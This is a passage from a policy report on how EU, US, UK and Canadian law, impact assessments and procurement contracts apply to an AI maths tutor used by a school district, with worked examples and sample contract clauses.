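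Turning the score off in one district may not change the classification, which depends on the provider's intended purpose. This provider sells the unit score as something a school may count toward grades. Under the Commission's approach, the product is therefore high-risk as sold, even for a district that never uses the score. To avoid that classification, the provider would have to remove the feature or consistently exclude grading as a use in everything it publishes about the product.

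Whether a system is high-risk can depend on how teachers use its output, even if its settings stay the same. One of the Commission's examples is a learning assistant that reports on each student at the end of a unit. It supports formative assessment, but it is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when they decide grades. In another example, a learning companion for neurodivergent students informs the teacher's instruction and has no role in grading, so it is not high-risk. The maths tutor's progress chart could serve either purpose, since one teacher might use it to plan a lesson and another to choose between two grades.

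If the provider invites the colleague's use in its materials, it has to treat the system as high-risk. If the provider has clearly ruled out that use and the district adopts it as policy anyway, the district may have changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25 the district would then take on a provider's obligations, including technical documentation for a model that it cannot inspect. It is less clear what happens when one teacher does this alone. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, and CADE reports that CDT Europe has asked the Commission to clarify when a deployer takes over a provider's responsibilities. In the meantime, the district can tell teachers in writing not to use the chart for grading, and can ask the provider to hide it when grades are due.

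### What high-risk status requires

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers and human oversight among the requirements. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out these requirements, along with those for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 26 covers deployers.

| Party | Duty | For the maths tutor |
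|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, with attention to under-18s | Find out which pupils the score misjudges and correct it |
| Provider | Use suitable data and look for bias in it | Check how well the data represent pupils who learn maths in a second language |
| Provider | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Record the events behind each score |
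| Provider | Tell deployers how accurate the system is and where it fails | Explain what the 95% mastery cutoff measures |
| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Let a teacher override a score |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions and give oversight to trained staff with the authority to act | Name the teachers who may overrule the tutor |
| Deployer | Watch for problems, report them, and suspend use if there is a serious risk | Tell the provider about a run of wrong scores |
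| Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep them until the time for disputing a grade has passed |
| Deployer | Tell learners that the system helps to make decisions about them | Notify pupils and parents before the first scored unit |

The six-month minimum is shorter than the five years that Brookings proposed for decision logs. If a parent disputes a year-end grade in July, the logs from October may no longer exist.

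Before selling the tutor, the provider must also set up a quality management system, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the product. For education uses, the provider does this assessment itself, so no outside body has to test the tutor before 8,000 pupils use it. This leaves much of the checking to buyers and to regulators after the sale.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The district would have to identify which pupils the tutor affects, how it could harm them, who oversees it and what happens if something goes wrong. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update the assessment when those facts change. A state school clearly has this duty, and a private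 school that provides public education probably does. A company selling a maths course to adults probably doesn't, unless it delivers the course as a public service. Public authorities must also register their use of the system. Article 86 gives learners a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems.

A 2026 amendment makes it somewhat easier to look for bias, but does not require anyone to do so. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that providers and deployers of any AI system may now exceptionally process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases.

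### Dates and fines

That amendment is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the high-risk rules for education by 16 months. The dates that matter for learner-facing AI are now these:

- **2 February 2025:** the ban on inferring emotions took effect, along with a duty on providers and deployers to see that their staff understand AI. The Omnibus has since softened that duty to supporting the development of staff knowledge.
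- **2 August 2025:** duties began for providers of general-purpose models, such as the firm whose language model runs the tutor's chat.
- **2 August 2026:** the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect. It covers the chat whether or not the tutor is high-risk.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk rules start to apply to the four education uses.

Lawmakers granted the delay partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then. Several member states had also not yet appointed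 all their authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its summary.

Products already on the market may have longer to comply. Article 111 exempts existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's draft counts a system as existing if it was on the market before 2 August 2026, the original start date, and the Omnibus has probably moved that cutoff along with the start date. If the provider sold the tutor before the cutoff and doesn't significantly change its design, a state school's pupils could wait until 2030 for the Act's high-risk protections. Replacing the language model behind the chat might or might not count as a significant change.

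Banned practices carry the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as Mills notes. Under Article 99, the maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching most provider and deployer duties on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators false or misleading information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for neglecting its high-risk duties, and a small firm with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

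Article 99, as adopted in 2024, does not list the fundamental rights impact assessment among the duties that carry the €15 million maximum fine, so the penalty for skipping one depends on national law. Each member state also decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies, so a school district that ignored its duties might face no fine in some countries.

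## Applying student data and privacy law

A provider can meet all its duties under the AI Act and still break the law by keeping a pupil's chat messages too long. Separate privacy laws govern who may collect data about learners, for what purpose, how long they may keep it, and whether they may train a model on it. The maths tutor holds four kinds of data:

- the pupil's name and login, which the district supplies
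- answers to exercises
- chat text, in which a pupil may write anything, including things about health or family
- the mastery estimate, which the software infers from the answers

The rules also depend on where the pupils live. If the district is in California, two federal laws and a state law apply to the tutor.

### FERPA and the vendor as a school official

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education. Parents can inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct them, and the school generally needs their written permission before disclosing the records to anyone else. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Venzke counted 16 exceptions to the permission rule and described them as narrow.

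Districts usually rely on the exception for school officials, which lets them share records with a vendor without asking 8,000 families. The regulations allow a school to treat a contractor as one of its officials on four conditions:

- The contractor does work that the school would otherwise give to its own staff.
- The school has direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains the records.
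- The contractor uses the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and does not pass them on without authority.
- The contractor fits the description of a school official in the school's yearly notice to parents.

Under these terms, the provider may receive students' names and collect their answers to run the tutor, but it may not use named records to build an unrelated product, because the district did not share them for that purpose.

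Direct control is probably the hardest condition to meet. The regulations don't define it, and a district that cannot inspect the provider's model has to exercise control through the contract. If the provider can change its standard terms at any time, the district has little control.

*AB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislature, notes that FERPA applies to schools and not to the companies that run educational websites and apps. This also makes the law poorly suited to governing those companies. If a company misuses pupils' answers, the district has to account for it to the Department of Education.

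It is uncertain how much of the tutor's data FERPA covers. An education record is one that relates directly to a student and that the school, or somebody acting for it, maintains (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A stored mastery estimate probably qualifies, which would entitle a parent to see it even though the tutor never displays it. Chat text that the provider deletes within a day may not qualify, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that pupils' papers are not yet education records while classmates are marking them. Schools may also disclose deidentified records without consent, so FERPA does little to stop a company from training a model on answers once it has removed everything that identifies a pupil.

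New federal rules could settle some of this, but they are late. EDUCAUSE's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025) gave January 2026 as the target for a proposal. By July, the target had moved to September, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). The Department of Education planned to cover the definition of education records, disclosures to vendors, complaints and enforcement, but it had apparently not published a proposal by early December.

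### COPPA and the school's consent

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) binds companies directly, but only for children under 13. Before collecting a child's data, a company must tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent. Parents can later review the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. The maths tutor's pupils are 11 to 14, so classmates may have different rights under COPPA, which protects about half of the pupils if their ages are evenly spread.

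The Federal Trade Commission (2025) amended the rule it enforces under COPPA and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Under the amended rule, companies must let parents agree to the collection and use of a child's data without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A chat service can therefore send a pupil's question to the firm whose language model writes the reply without separate consent for that disclosure. It does need separate consent to let that firm keep the question to train its next model, and in explaining the rule the Commission names AI training as a use that requires it. The separate consent requirement covers only disclosure to others, so if the provider trains its own model on data it already holds, the ordinary requirements of notice and consent apply.

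The amended rule also forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. They may hold it only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose they collected it for, and they must publish a retention policy with a timeframe for deletion. A provider that stores chat text "to improve our services", with no end date, would break this rule.

A vendor could hardly collect thousands of consent forms for every product a school uses, so Federal Trade Commission guidance on COPPA allows the school to consent in the parents' place, provided the company uses the data for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. This practice, called school authorisation, has never been part of the COPPA rule itself. The Commission proposed adding it in January 2024, but dropped the idea because the Department of Education had announced changes to FERPA that might have conflicted with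 it. For now, the Commission enforces COPPA in schools according to its existing guidance.

The abandoned proposal would have required a written agreement naming the person who authorised the collection, and it would have let companies use the data to improve the service the school had chosen. Without it, it is unclear whether one teacher who signs a class up for a free tool can consent for 30 families. The guidance recommends but does not require that the school or district make the decision. It is also unclear when improving a company's product counts as an "educational purpose". A school probably cannot give the separate consent for an outside firm to train its own model, since the training would serve that firm's own commercial purpose. The Commission is waiting for a FERPA proposal that has missed two target dates, so these questions could remain unresolved for some time.

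### Who AB 1159 covers

California has regulated educational technology companies directly since 2014. Its law, now known as KOPIPA, bans them from selling pupils' data, using it for targeted advertising, or building profiles of pupils for non-school purposes. The law covered only products that were "designed and marketed" for schools and "primarily" used there. The Markup's *California tried to protect students' data. Tech companies found loopholes* (2026) describes how companies avoided the law by arguing that their products didn't meet this definition. The language app Duolingo, for example, has a version for schools but is also popular with adults.

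Assembly Bill 1159, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, removes "primarily" and changes "and" to "or". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), applies to any operator who knows that a product is used for school purposes and who designed or marketed it for those purposes. It also applies to anyone working on the operator's behalf, which probably includes the firm behind the tutor's chat. Schools and districts are not operators. The changes for schools and preschools take effect on 1 January 2027.

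A general-audience product remains exempt from AB 1159 if nobody designed or marketed it for schools, even if pupils log in with a school account. For example, the exemption covers an ordinary chatbot that a 13-year-old asks for help with fractions at home. It probably covers much of the AI that pupils use, because no school licensed those products.

### Training a model and personalising for a pupil

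An operator may not knowingly use covered information to train a generative AI system or to develop any AI system. Covered information means personally identifiable material about a pupil, including test results, search activity, voice recordings and information about behaviour. California defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer.

Two other provisions complicate the ban. One lets operators use pupil data for adaptive learning. The other, which directly follows the list of bans, lets them use information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" their own product. Read literally, this second provision would let the provider train the tutor on answers with pupils' names attached, as long as the provider called this an improvement.

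That reading would leave little of the ban, and the bill's history counts against it. CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026), a tracker that shows each version, includes an earlier draft that allowed training for school purposes and the school's benefit. The legislature took the exception out. The enacted law also separately permits companies to improve educational products with deidentified data, which they would hardly need if named data were already available for the purpose. A court could reconcile the provisions by allowing the company to use named data to fix a fault or see where pupils get stuck, but not to train a model. Until one does, the provider is safest if it treats three uses of the tutor's data differently:

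1. Updating one pupil's mastery estimate from that pupil's answers is adaptive learning, and the law allows it.
2. Recalculating the slip and guess rates for everybody from 8,000 pupils' named answers is probably developing an AI system. The provider should deidentify the answers first.
3. Fine-tuning the chat's language model on pupils' conversations is training, so the same condition applies and is much harder to meet.

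A list of right and wrong answers is fairly easy to deidentify, but a message such as "my brother plays for Lincoln under-15s and he says you flip the second fraction" points to a school and a household. California's definition of deidentified data excludes information that anyone could reasonably link to either. The company must also commit publicly not to reidentify the data, bind anyone who receives it to the same terms, and let the district review its deidentification method before using the data.

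Districts pressed for that last safeguard. The Senate Committee on Education's *AB 1159* (2026) pointed out that an earlier version let companies judge their own deidentification, and a representative of the Los Angeles school district raised concerns about the definition at a later hearing. Under the enacted law, a district can block the use of the data if it reviews the method and finds it inadequate. But districts don't have to review the method, and a small district with nobody qualified to do so will probably let the company decide.

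Operators may not knowingly collect, use, keep or disclose information about a pupil's immigration status, sexual orientation, gender identity, or reproductive or sexual health. A pupil can still type such information into the chat unprompted. The word "knowingly" gives the provider some protection, but once staff find such a message, the provider can hardly justify keeping it.

For the California district, the rules come to roughly this.

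| Data | Who may collect it, and why | How long they may keep it | May it train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and login | Provider, to run the pupil's account | Until the account is no longer needed or the district asks for deletion | No |
| Answers | Provider, to choose exercises and report to teachers | As long as teaching requires; results that are official school records may stay longer | After deidentification |
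| Chat text | Provider and the firm whose model it rents, to write replies | Usually not long, since a reply takes seconds | After deidentification, which is difficult |
| Mastery estimate | Provider, to personalise teaching for that pupil | As long as it guides teaching | After deidentification |

AB 1159 also requires a written retention policy, and the company may not keep a record longer than the school does. Other states may be more permissive. Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* that New Mexico's proposed rule would allow some AI training on student data and exempt existing vendor contracts, which California's law does not exempt.

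### College students and the right to sue

From 1 July 2027, similar rules will protect students at accredited colleges and vocational programmes in California. The state's 2.9 million college students had no equivalent protection, according to *Privacy for every student*, an explainer by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill. The gap also affected high-school students who took college courses. The college chapter adds precise location to the list of data that companies may not collect.

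Most college students are adults. At a June hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), Senator Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh asked why AB 1159 treated them almost like minors. The sponsor's witness replied that students cannot freely refuse a privacy policy when their graded homework depends on the product. It is also unclear whose consent would count, since the district, the teacher and the student could each claim to give it. The bill therefore mostly lists what companies may and may not do, regardless of what a student has agreed to. Senator Christopher Cabaldon supported the bill at the hearing but argued that the right to privacy in California's constitution includes an adult's right to decide who gets their data.

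The sponsor's argument is stronger for a required textbook than for a service that students seek out. The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, warned that the bill would stop it from sending scores to scholarship programmes. Legislators accepted part of this objection, and the law they passed lets testing bodies share data for scholarships and financial aid under a contract that restricts further use.

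The College Board also argued that the training ban would effectively keep AI tools out of California's classrooms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that companies could still train on deidentified data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) added, in a letter supporting the bill, that the large AI companies already promise not to train on data from their education products, as OpenAI did in its contract with California State University. Those promises show that a ban is workable for a company with other sources of training data. A ban could be harder on a small maker of maths software whose best evidence about how children learn fractions is the children's own work, but that company could still use deidentified answers. The ban is therefore likely to burden mainly chat products.

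Industry fought hardest over the private right of action, which lets the person harmed sue without waiting for a public authority. Until now only the state could enforce these laws, and it brought its first public case under KOPIPA in late 2025. A pupil who suffers actual damages, or a parent on the pupil's behalf, will be able to seek those damages or $500 per violation, whichever is larger, along with punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. They will also be able to sue on behalf of a class of pupils in the same position. If all 8,000 pupils qualified, one violation would cost the provider at least $4 million.

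Before suing, the pupil must give the company 60 days' written notice. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse letter and the California Legislature's January 2026 analysis, *AB 1159*, cite the 45 days in earlier versions of the bill. If the company puts the matter right within the 60 days, or agrees to do so within a reasonable time, a pupil suing alone cannot continue. To stop a class action, the company must also make a reasonable effort to identify the other pupils, offer them the same remedy and end the violation. Anyone who sues must send the complaint to the state attorney general within ten days.

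TechNet, a trade association, and its allies told legislators that an expansive right to sue would bring costly litigation and reduce the supply of useful tools. The sponsor replied that only vendors could be sued and that the bill copied a 2020 law on student loans, which had not produced abusive lawsuits. At the June hearing, a representative of college bookstores conceded that the right to sue was notably narrow, but still feared that colleges would have to hand over documents and argue with vendors about who should pay.

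The right may be too narrow to enforce the training ban. The sponsor's witness told the senators that actual damages are incredibly hard to prove in privacy cases, and a pupil whose fractions homework went into a training set may have lost nothing that a court can measure. It is also unclear how a company could correct such a violation. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) points out that nobody can get student information back once a model has learned from it. AB 1159 doesn't specify whether the company would have to retrain the model or could just promise to stop. Enforcement of this part of the law will probably still depend largely on the attorney general.

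### Europe and the UK

If the district is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. It covers personal data in every sector, and the UK has its own version. The district is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is its processor, which acts on the district's instructions. The district needs a legal basis under the GDPR for each purpose. A state school normally relies on its public task of teaching, which national law must define, and the data must be necessary for that task. A name, a set of answers and a current mastery estimate easily meet this requirement, but a three-year archive of chat messages probably doesn't.

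Consent is a weak legal basis in schools because it counts only if people can refuse without suffering for it, and a pupil who refuses to use the class's AI tutor misses the homework. The GDPR's recitals treat consent to a public authority as doubtful for this reason, and Sweden's regulator rejected it in 2019 when a school used facial recognition to take attendance. Parents can also withdraw consent at any time, which would leave the school running a second system for their children. A consent form therefore offers parents a choice that the school cannot really honour, though it may look more respectful than relying on public task as the legal basis.

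The GDPR does not ban training models on pupils' data outright, but a provider that does so for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. It would usually claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the pupils' interests, with particular care because they are children. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that a legitimate interest can support AI training in some cases, but warned that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A European provider therefore has more room than a Californian one to argue for training on named data, though it can be less certain of the result.

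Before the tutor goes live, the district will almost certainly have to complete a data protection impact assessment, because the software uses new technology to profile thousands of children. The assessment must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to pupils and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the district must consult the regulator before starting. The district can build on this document for the fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act.

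Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Placing a pupil in a lower maths set for a year might be significant enough to count, but choosing the next fractions exercise is not. Article 22 may still apply if a teacher signs off the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it, and the same reasoning could apply when a teacher always copies an AI tutor's score into the report.

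The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with the more permissive Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may generally let software make significant decisions if it informs the people affected and allows them to comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and the teacher who copies scores without looking would probably not count as meaningfully involved here either. An English school could therefore automate placement in maths sets more easily than a French one, but would still have to let each pupil contest their placement.

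The UK also has a children's code, a set of 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. It asks companies to put children's best interests first, collect as little data as possible, and switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. The code allows profiling that the core service cannot work without, such as a tutor's estimate of what a pupil has mastered. It applies to a school product if the provider uses pupils' data for its own research or product development. The UK regulator's guidance excludes a provider that only follows the school's instructions for the school's educational purposes. The code also applies to a tutor that a child downloads at home, however the provider uses the data.

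### Lawful data, worse teaching

A tutor can comply with all these rules and still teach one group of pupils badly. Suppose its chat explains word problems in long English sentences. Pupils who are still learning English give up on the explanation sooner, so the chat shows them the worked solution. They copy its pattern in the next exercise and get the answer right without understanding it. These pupils then have a 50% chance of answering correctly without the skill, but the tutor uses 20% for everyone.

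After three right answers in a row, the tutor still estimates a 98.9% probability that the pupil has the skill, and moves the pupil on. With the true guess rate, the same calculation gives about 86%. Roughly one in seven of these pupils leaves the topic without the skill, compared with about one in 90 of the others.

The provider has not broken any US data rule. It collects only what the tutor needs, under the district's control and with the school's authorisation. It deletes the chat on schedule and does not use named data for training. AB 1159 expressly permits the adaptive use that causes the harm. A parent could ask the school to correct the record under FERPA, but the record accurately shows three right answers and the number the formula calculates from them.

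European law comes closer to addressing the problem. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar (2026) argue in *Beyond Compliance* that a system can comply with FERPA and the GDPR and still treat students unfairly, and in comparing existing rules they credit neither law with addressing equity. Their paper is conceptual, and its example is an invented university warning system. They give the GDPR slightly too little credit, since it requires personal data to be accurate and used fairly, and its impact assessments should consider the risk of discrimination. A careful assessment might have caught the problem with the chat. But the GDPR doesn't limit the gap between groups or require the district to measure what pupils learned, so an assessment that covered only security and retention could easily go unnoticed.

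Privacy rules can make the unfairness harder to find. The provider cannot compare the two groups without knowing which pupils are learning English, and a company that collects as little data as possible may not have asked. In California, testing the chat's model on identifiable conversations counts as training it, even if the company is looking for bias. The district already records which pupils are learning English, and AB 1159 does not restrict schools, so the district can match that record with the results of its own paper test and give the provider only the totals for each group.

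## Assessing a product before purchase and writing the contract

A district has the most influence over a provider before teachers have planned a year around its product. The steps below start with the checks that take the least time and money, so that staff can drop an unsuitable product before two schools spend a term trying it.

| Step | What the district does | Stop the purchase if |
|---|---|---|
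| 1. Inventory | Lists the AI that pupils already use, including free tools and features inside other products | A product it already has does the job |
| 2. Sorting by consequence | Works out whether the output can affect a grade, a placement or discipline | The law bans the use, or nobody can say what the product is for |
| 3. Impact assessment | Writes down whom the product could harm and what will prevent it | A serious harm has no safeguard |
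| 4. Evidence request | Asks for error rates, results by learner group, suppliers, accounts and references | The provider refuses, or its evidence comes from a different product or age group |
| 5. Limited trial | Runs the product in two schools for a term, with scores switched off | It fails a requirement and the provider can't fix it before launch |
| 6. Decision | Names the official who approves the purchase and publishes the reasons | An option without AI would do about as well |
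| 7. Contract | Turns its requirements into duties | The provider rejects the clauses on audits, training or exit |
| 8. Review date | Sets the day on which permission to use the product lapses | The contract renews automatically |

*Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes that US states require most of this. Its strictest rules would cover high-risk systems, including those that influence discipline, placement or grading, so the maths tutor would qualify once its unit score counts. Before buying such a system, a district would complete a checklist recording who tested the product and whether they had a financial interest in selling it. The district would also publish an impact assessment with a summary for parents, and later an annual report on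 errors, complaints and how often staff overrode the software. Authorisation would end after three years unless the district could show accuracy, educational benefit and no unexplained gaps between groups. States would also prohibit or strictly limit some products, such as software that predicts misconduct to justify a suspension. These proposals are untested, and the memo includes no results from districts.

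### Tools that never reach the purchasing office

A teacher who signs a class up for a free chatbot accepts the company's standard terms with one click, and nobody assesses the product or negotiates the terms. Some companies also approach teachers directly. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic launched a product for teachers that summer and pledged to align its protections for student data with FERPA. In August, Anthropic clarified that teachers who upload pupils' work might still violate FERPA unless their district approves.

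A district can block unapproved tools on its own network, but staff will bypass an approval process that takes six months. For a tool that collects no pupil data and affects no grade, a two-page form with an answer in ten working days is probably enough. The district can then keep the full sequence for products like the tutor.

A provider can also add AI to a product that the district has already approved. Suppose the district bought the maths tutor in 2023, before it had a chat function, and the provider added the chat in an overnight update. Pupils would be typing free text into a language model that nobody at the district had assessed. The district can treat a feature as a new purchase if it involves a new kind of data, output or use in grading, but the contract needs to keep such features off until the district agrees.

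The inventory has to identify both problems. Free tools won't appear on invoices, so staff also need to check network logs and login records and ask teachers, without threatening to punish them, what they use. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US districts, have paused much of their students' AI use for a year and plan extensive audits of their technology contracts and AI tools, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026).

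### Scoring the impact

Canada's federal departments must complete a scored impact assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data (55 points) and about impact on people (52) make up nearly two-thirds of the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels:

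- level I, little or no impact: up to 25%
- level II, moderate: 26% to 50%
- level III, high: 51% to 75%
- level IV, very high: 76% or more

If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. Below that, it deducts nothing.

Canadian schools are under provincial control, so the rule doesn't bind them, but the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is open source and anyone may use it. Our district fills it in twice, first with the tutor as a practice tool and then with the unit score counting towards the term grade. The term grade helps decide a pupil's maths set for the next year. The questions below follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The points are illustrative and assume that each question's four answers score from 1 to 4.

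| Question | Practice only | Unit score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Can the effects be reversed? | Reversible: 1 | Difficult to reverse: 3 |
| How long could they last? | Brief: 1 | Years: 3 |
| Effect on rights or freedoms | Little: 1 | Moderate: 2 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Moderate: 2 | High: 3 |
| Effect on economic interests | Little: 1 | Moderate: 2 |
| Effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone | Moderate: 2 | High: 3 |
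| All other answers | 74 | 74 |
| Total | 82 (49%): level II | 90 (53%): level III |

The level determines which safeguards the department owes. In the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they include these:

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
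| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of how the system works | As level III |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and a course | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

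If the district adopts the same rules, a teacher must decide every grade that uses the unit score, staff must take a course, and the superintendent must approve the system. None of this is required while the tutor only offers practice.

A single answer can have the same effect. In an older version of the form, using data from several sources added four points. If that weight still applied, connecting the practice-only tutor to the district's pupil records would raise its score to 86, or 51%, and put it in level III.

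The deduction for mitigation lowers the score. With 62 mitigation points, the graded version falls from 90 to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum, and returns to level II. Thorough audit trails and consultation would then remove the requirement that a teacher make the final decision. A district that borrows the form would do better to base its safeguards on the score before the deduction.

It should also reverse the Secretariat's instruction that departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Some questions have an "unsure" option, but on the others a district that knows little about the provider's model would get a lower risk score than one that had investigated. Scoring unknown answers as the worst case would give the provider a reason to supply the information.

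Canada's method relies on self-assessment (World Privacy Forum, 2024), and a completed form shows how leniently a department can rate itself. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefit and closes those it expects to change nothing. The department described the worst case as a claimant who is owed more money but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. It nevertheless rated the effect on economic interests as "little to no impact". The system scored 30 points, which put it in level I, where the department needed no outside review. The department also answered that the system connects to other IT systems and then, in the mitigation section, that it connects to none. Each answer either helped the department or did it little harm, and outsiders can spot the contradiction only because the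 department published the form.

The form has a larger gap for schools, because a department can predict that a system will be "very effective" without giving evidence, and none of its questions cover whether anyone learns. The district has to add its own requirements, starting with the paper test given two weeks after the tutor moves a pupil on.

### Evidence and a limited trial

The evidence request should cover what the assessment left unknown. For the tutor, the district asks what the 95% mastery threshold measures, how often the estimate is wrong for 11- to 14-year-olds, how well second-language pupils and disabled pupils do, and which company supplies the model behind the chat. Vendors' documents can mislead, so staff use the trial to check the most important claims.

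Suppose 600 pupils take part, 60 of whom are learning maths in a second language. If about 80% of those 60 pass the paper test, the margin of error is around 10 points either way. The trial could reveal a 25-point gap but couldn't show that any gap is within the district's 5-point limit. The district therefore needs a right to results throughout the contract. A trial is better for checking practical matters, such as whether the log records every skip, whether deleted chats disappear, and whether the export file opens in other software.

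Pupils can also help judge the product. In an Australian study, Gulson, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested ways of involving schools in AI policy and found that students' contributions changed adults' assumptions and made concerns about equity more concrete.

### The collapse of Los Angeles's chatbot

In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to be a personal assistant for students. The district had a contract worth up to $6 million with AllHere, a small start-up. In June, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave because it was running out of money, and the district, which had paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off. That November, federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors by inflating its revenue and customer list.

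The Federation of American Scientists cites the case as an example of a start-up misusing student data. Much of the public account came from a former senior engineer at AllHere, who said that the chatbot shared students' information with outside companies unnecessarily and processed some of it overseas, against the district's rules.

A request for financial accounts and references might have raised doubts about AllHere, though investors with more to lose had apparently missed the problem. A contract can limit the damage even when such checks fail. The district can pay for features after they are delivered and working, and keep its own copy of the records. It can also plan how to carry on without the software, a topic covered in Canada's form. For the maths tutor, the backup could be printed exercises for each unit.

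### Contract clauses

The district attaches its table of requirements to the contract and states how much of the fee it may withhold for each one the product fails to meet. It also needs clauses that let it check whether the product meets the requirements and act on the results. The sample wording below is a starting point for a lawyer.

| Clause | What it secures | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
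| Access for auditors | Someone outside the company can test the version pupils use | "The Provider shall give the District's auditor test accounts and logs within ten working days." |
| Results by learner group | The district can compare groups without telling the provider who is in them | "Each term the Provider shall supply results that the District can match to its own pupil records." |
| Notice of model changes | Staff can repeat key checks before pupils get the new version | "The Provider shall give 30 days' notice before it or a supplier changes a model or threshold." |
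| Limits on training | Pupils' work does not become raw material for other products | "Neither the Provider nor its suppliers shall train any model on pupil data, named or deidentified." |
| Deletion | Old chats cannot leak or find a new use | "The Provider shall delete chat text after 30 days and certify deletion of all pupil data at exit." |
| Suspension | The district can stop harm before it has proved a breach | "The District may switch off any feature immediately and owes no fee while it is off." |
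| Exit | The district can leave, or survive the provider's collapse | "The Provider shall export all records free of charge, in a standard format, on request at any time." |

The contract should also state that it overrides any online terms that a teacher or pupil accepts. Otherwise, they could undo a negotiated clause by clicking on an update notice.

Providers will probably resist audit access more than any other contract term. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to test proprietary software and to bring in outside reviewers, and it requires suppliers to hand over every released version. A school district is unlikely to get a copy of a language model it rents, but test accounts and logs are a reasonable substitute because they show how the product behaves.

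The notice clause can be hard to meet for a provider that rents its model, because the supplier may give it little warning. Urgent security fixes should not have to wait 30 days, so the contract can exempt them if the provider reports them within a day or two. The full paper test would take longer than the notice period, so the district needs a short set of test questions that it can rerun in an afternoon.

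The Federation of American Scientists proposes similar clauses but would allow companies to train models on pupil data with parents' consent. The sample's outright ban is easier to check and doesn't depend on consent that parents may feel unable to refuse.

### Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union

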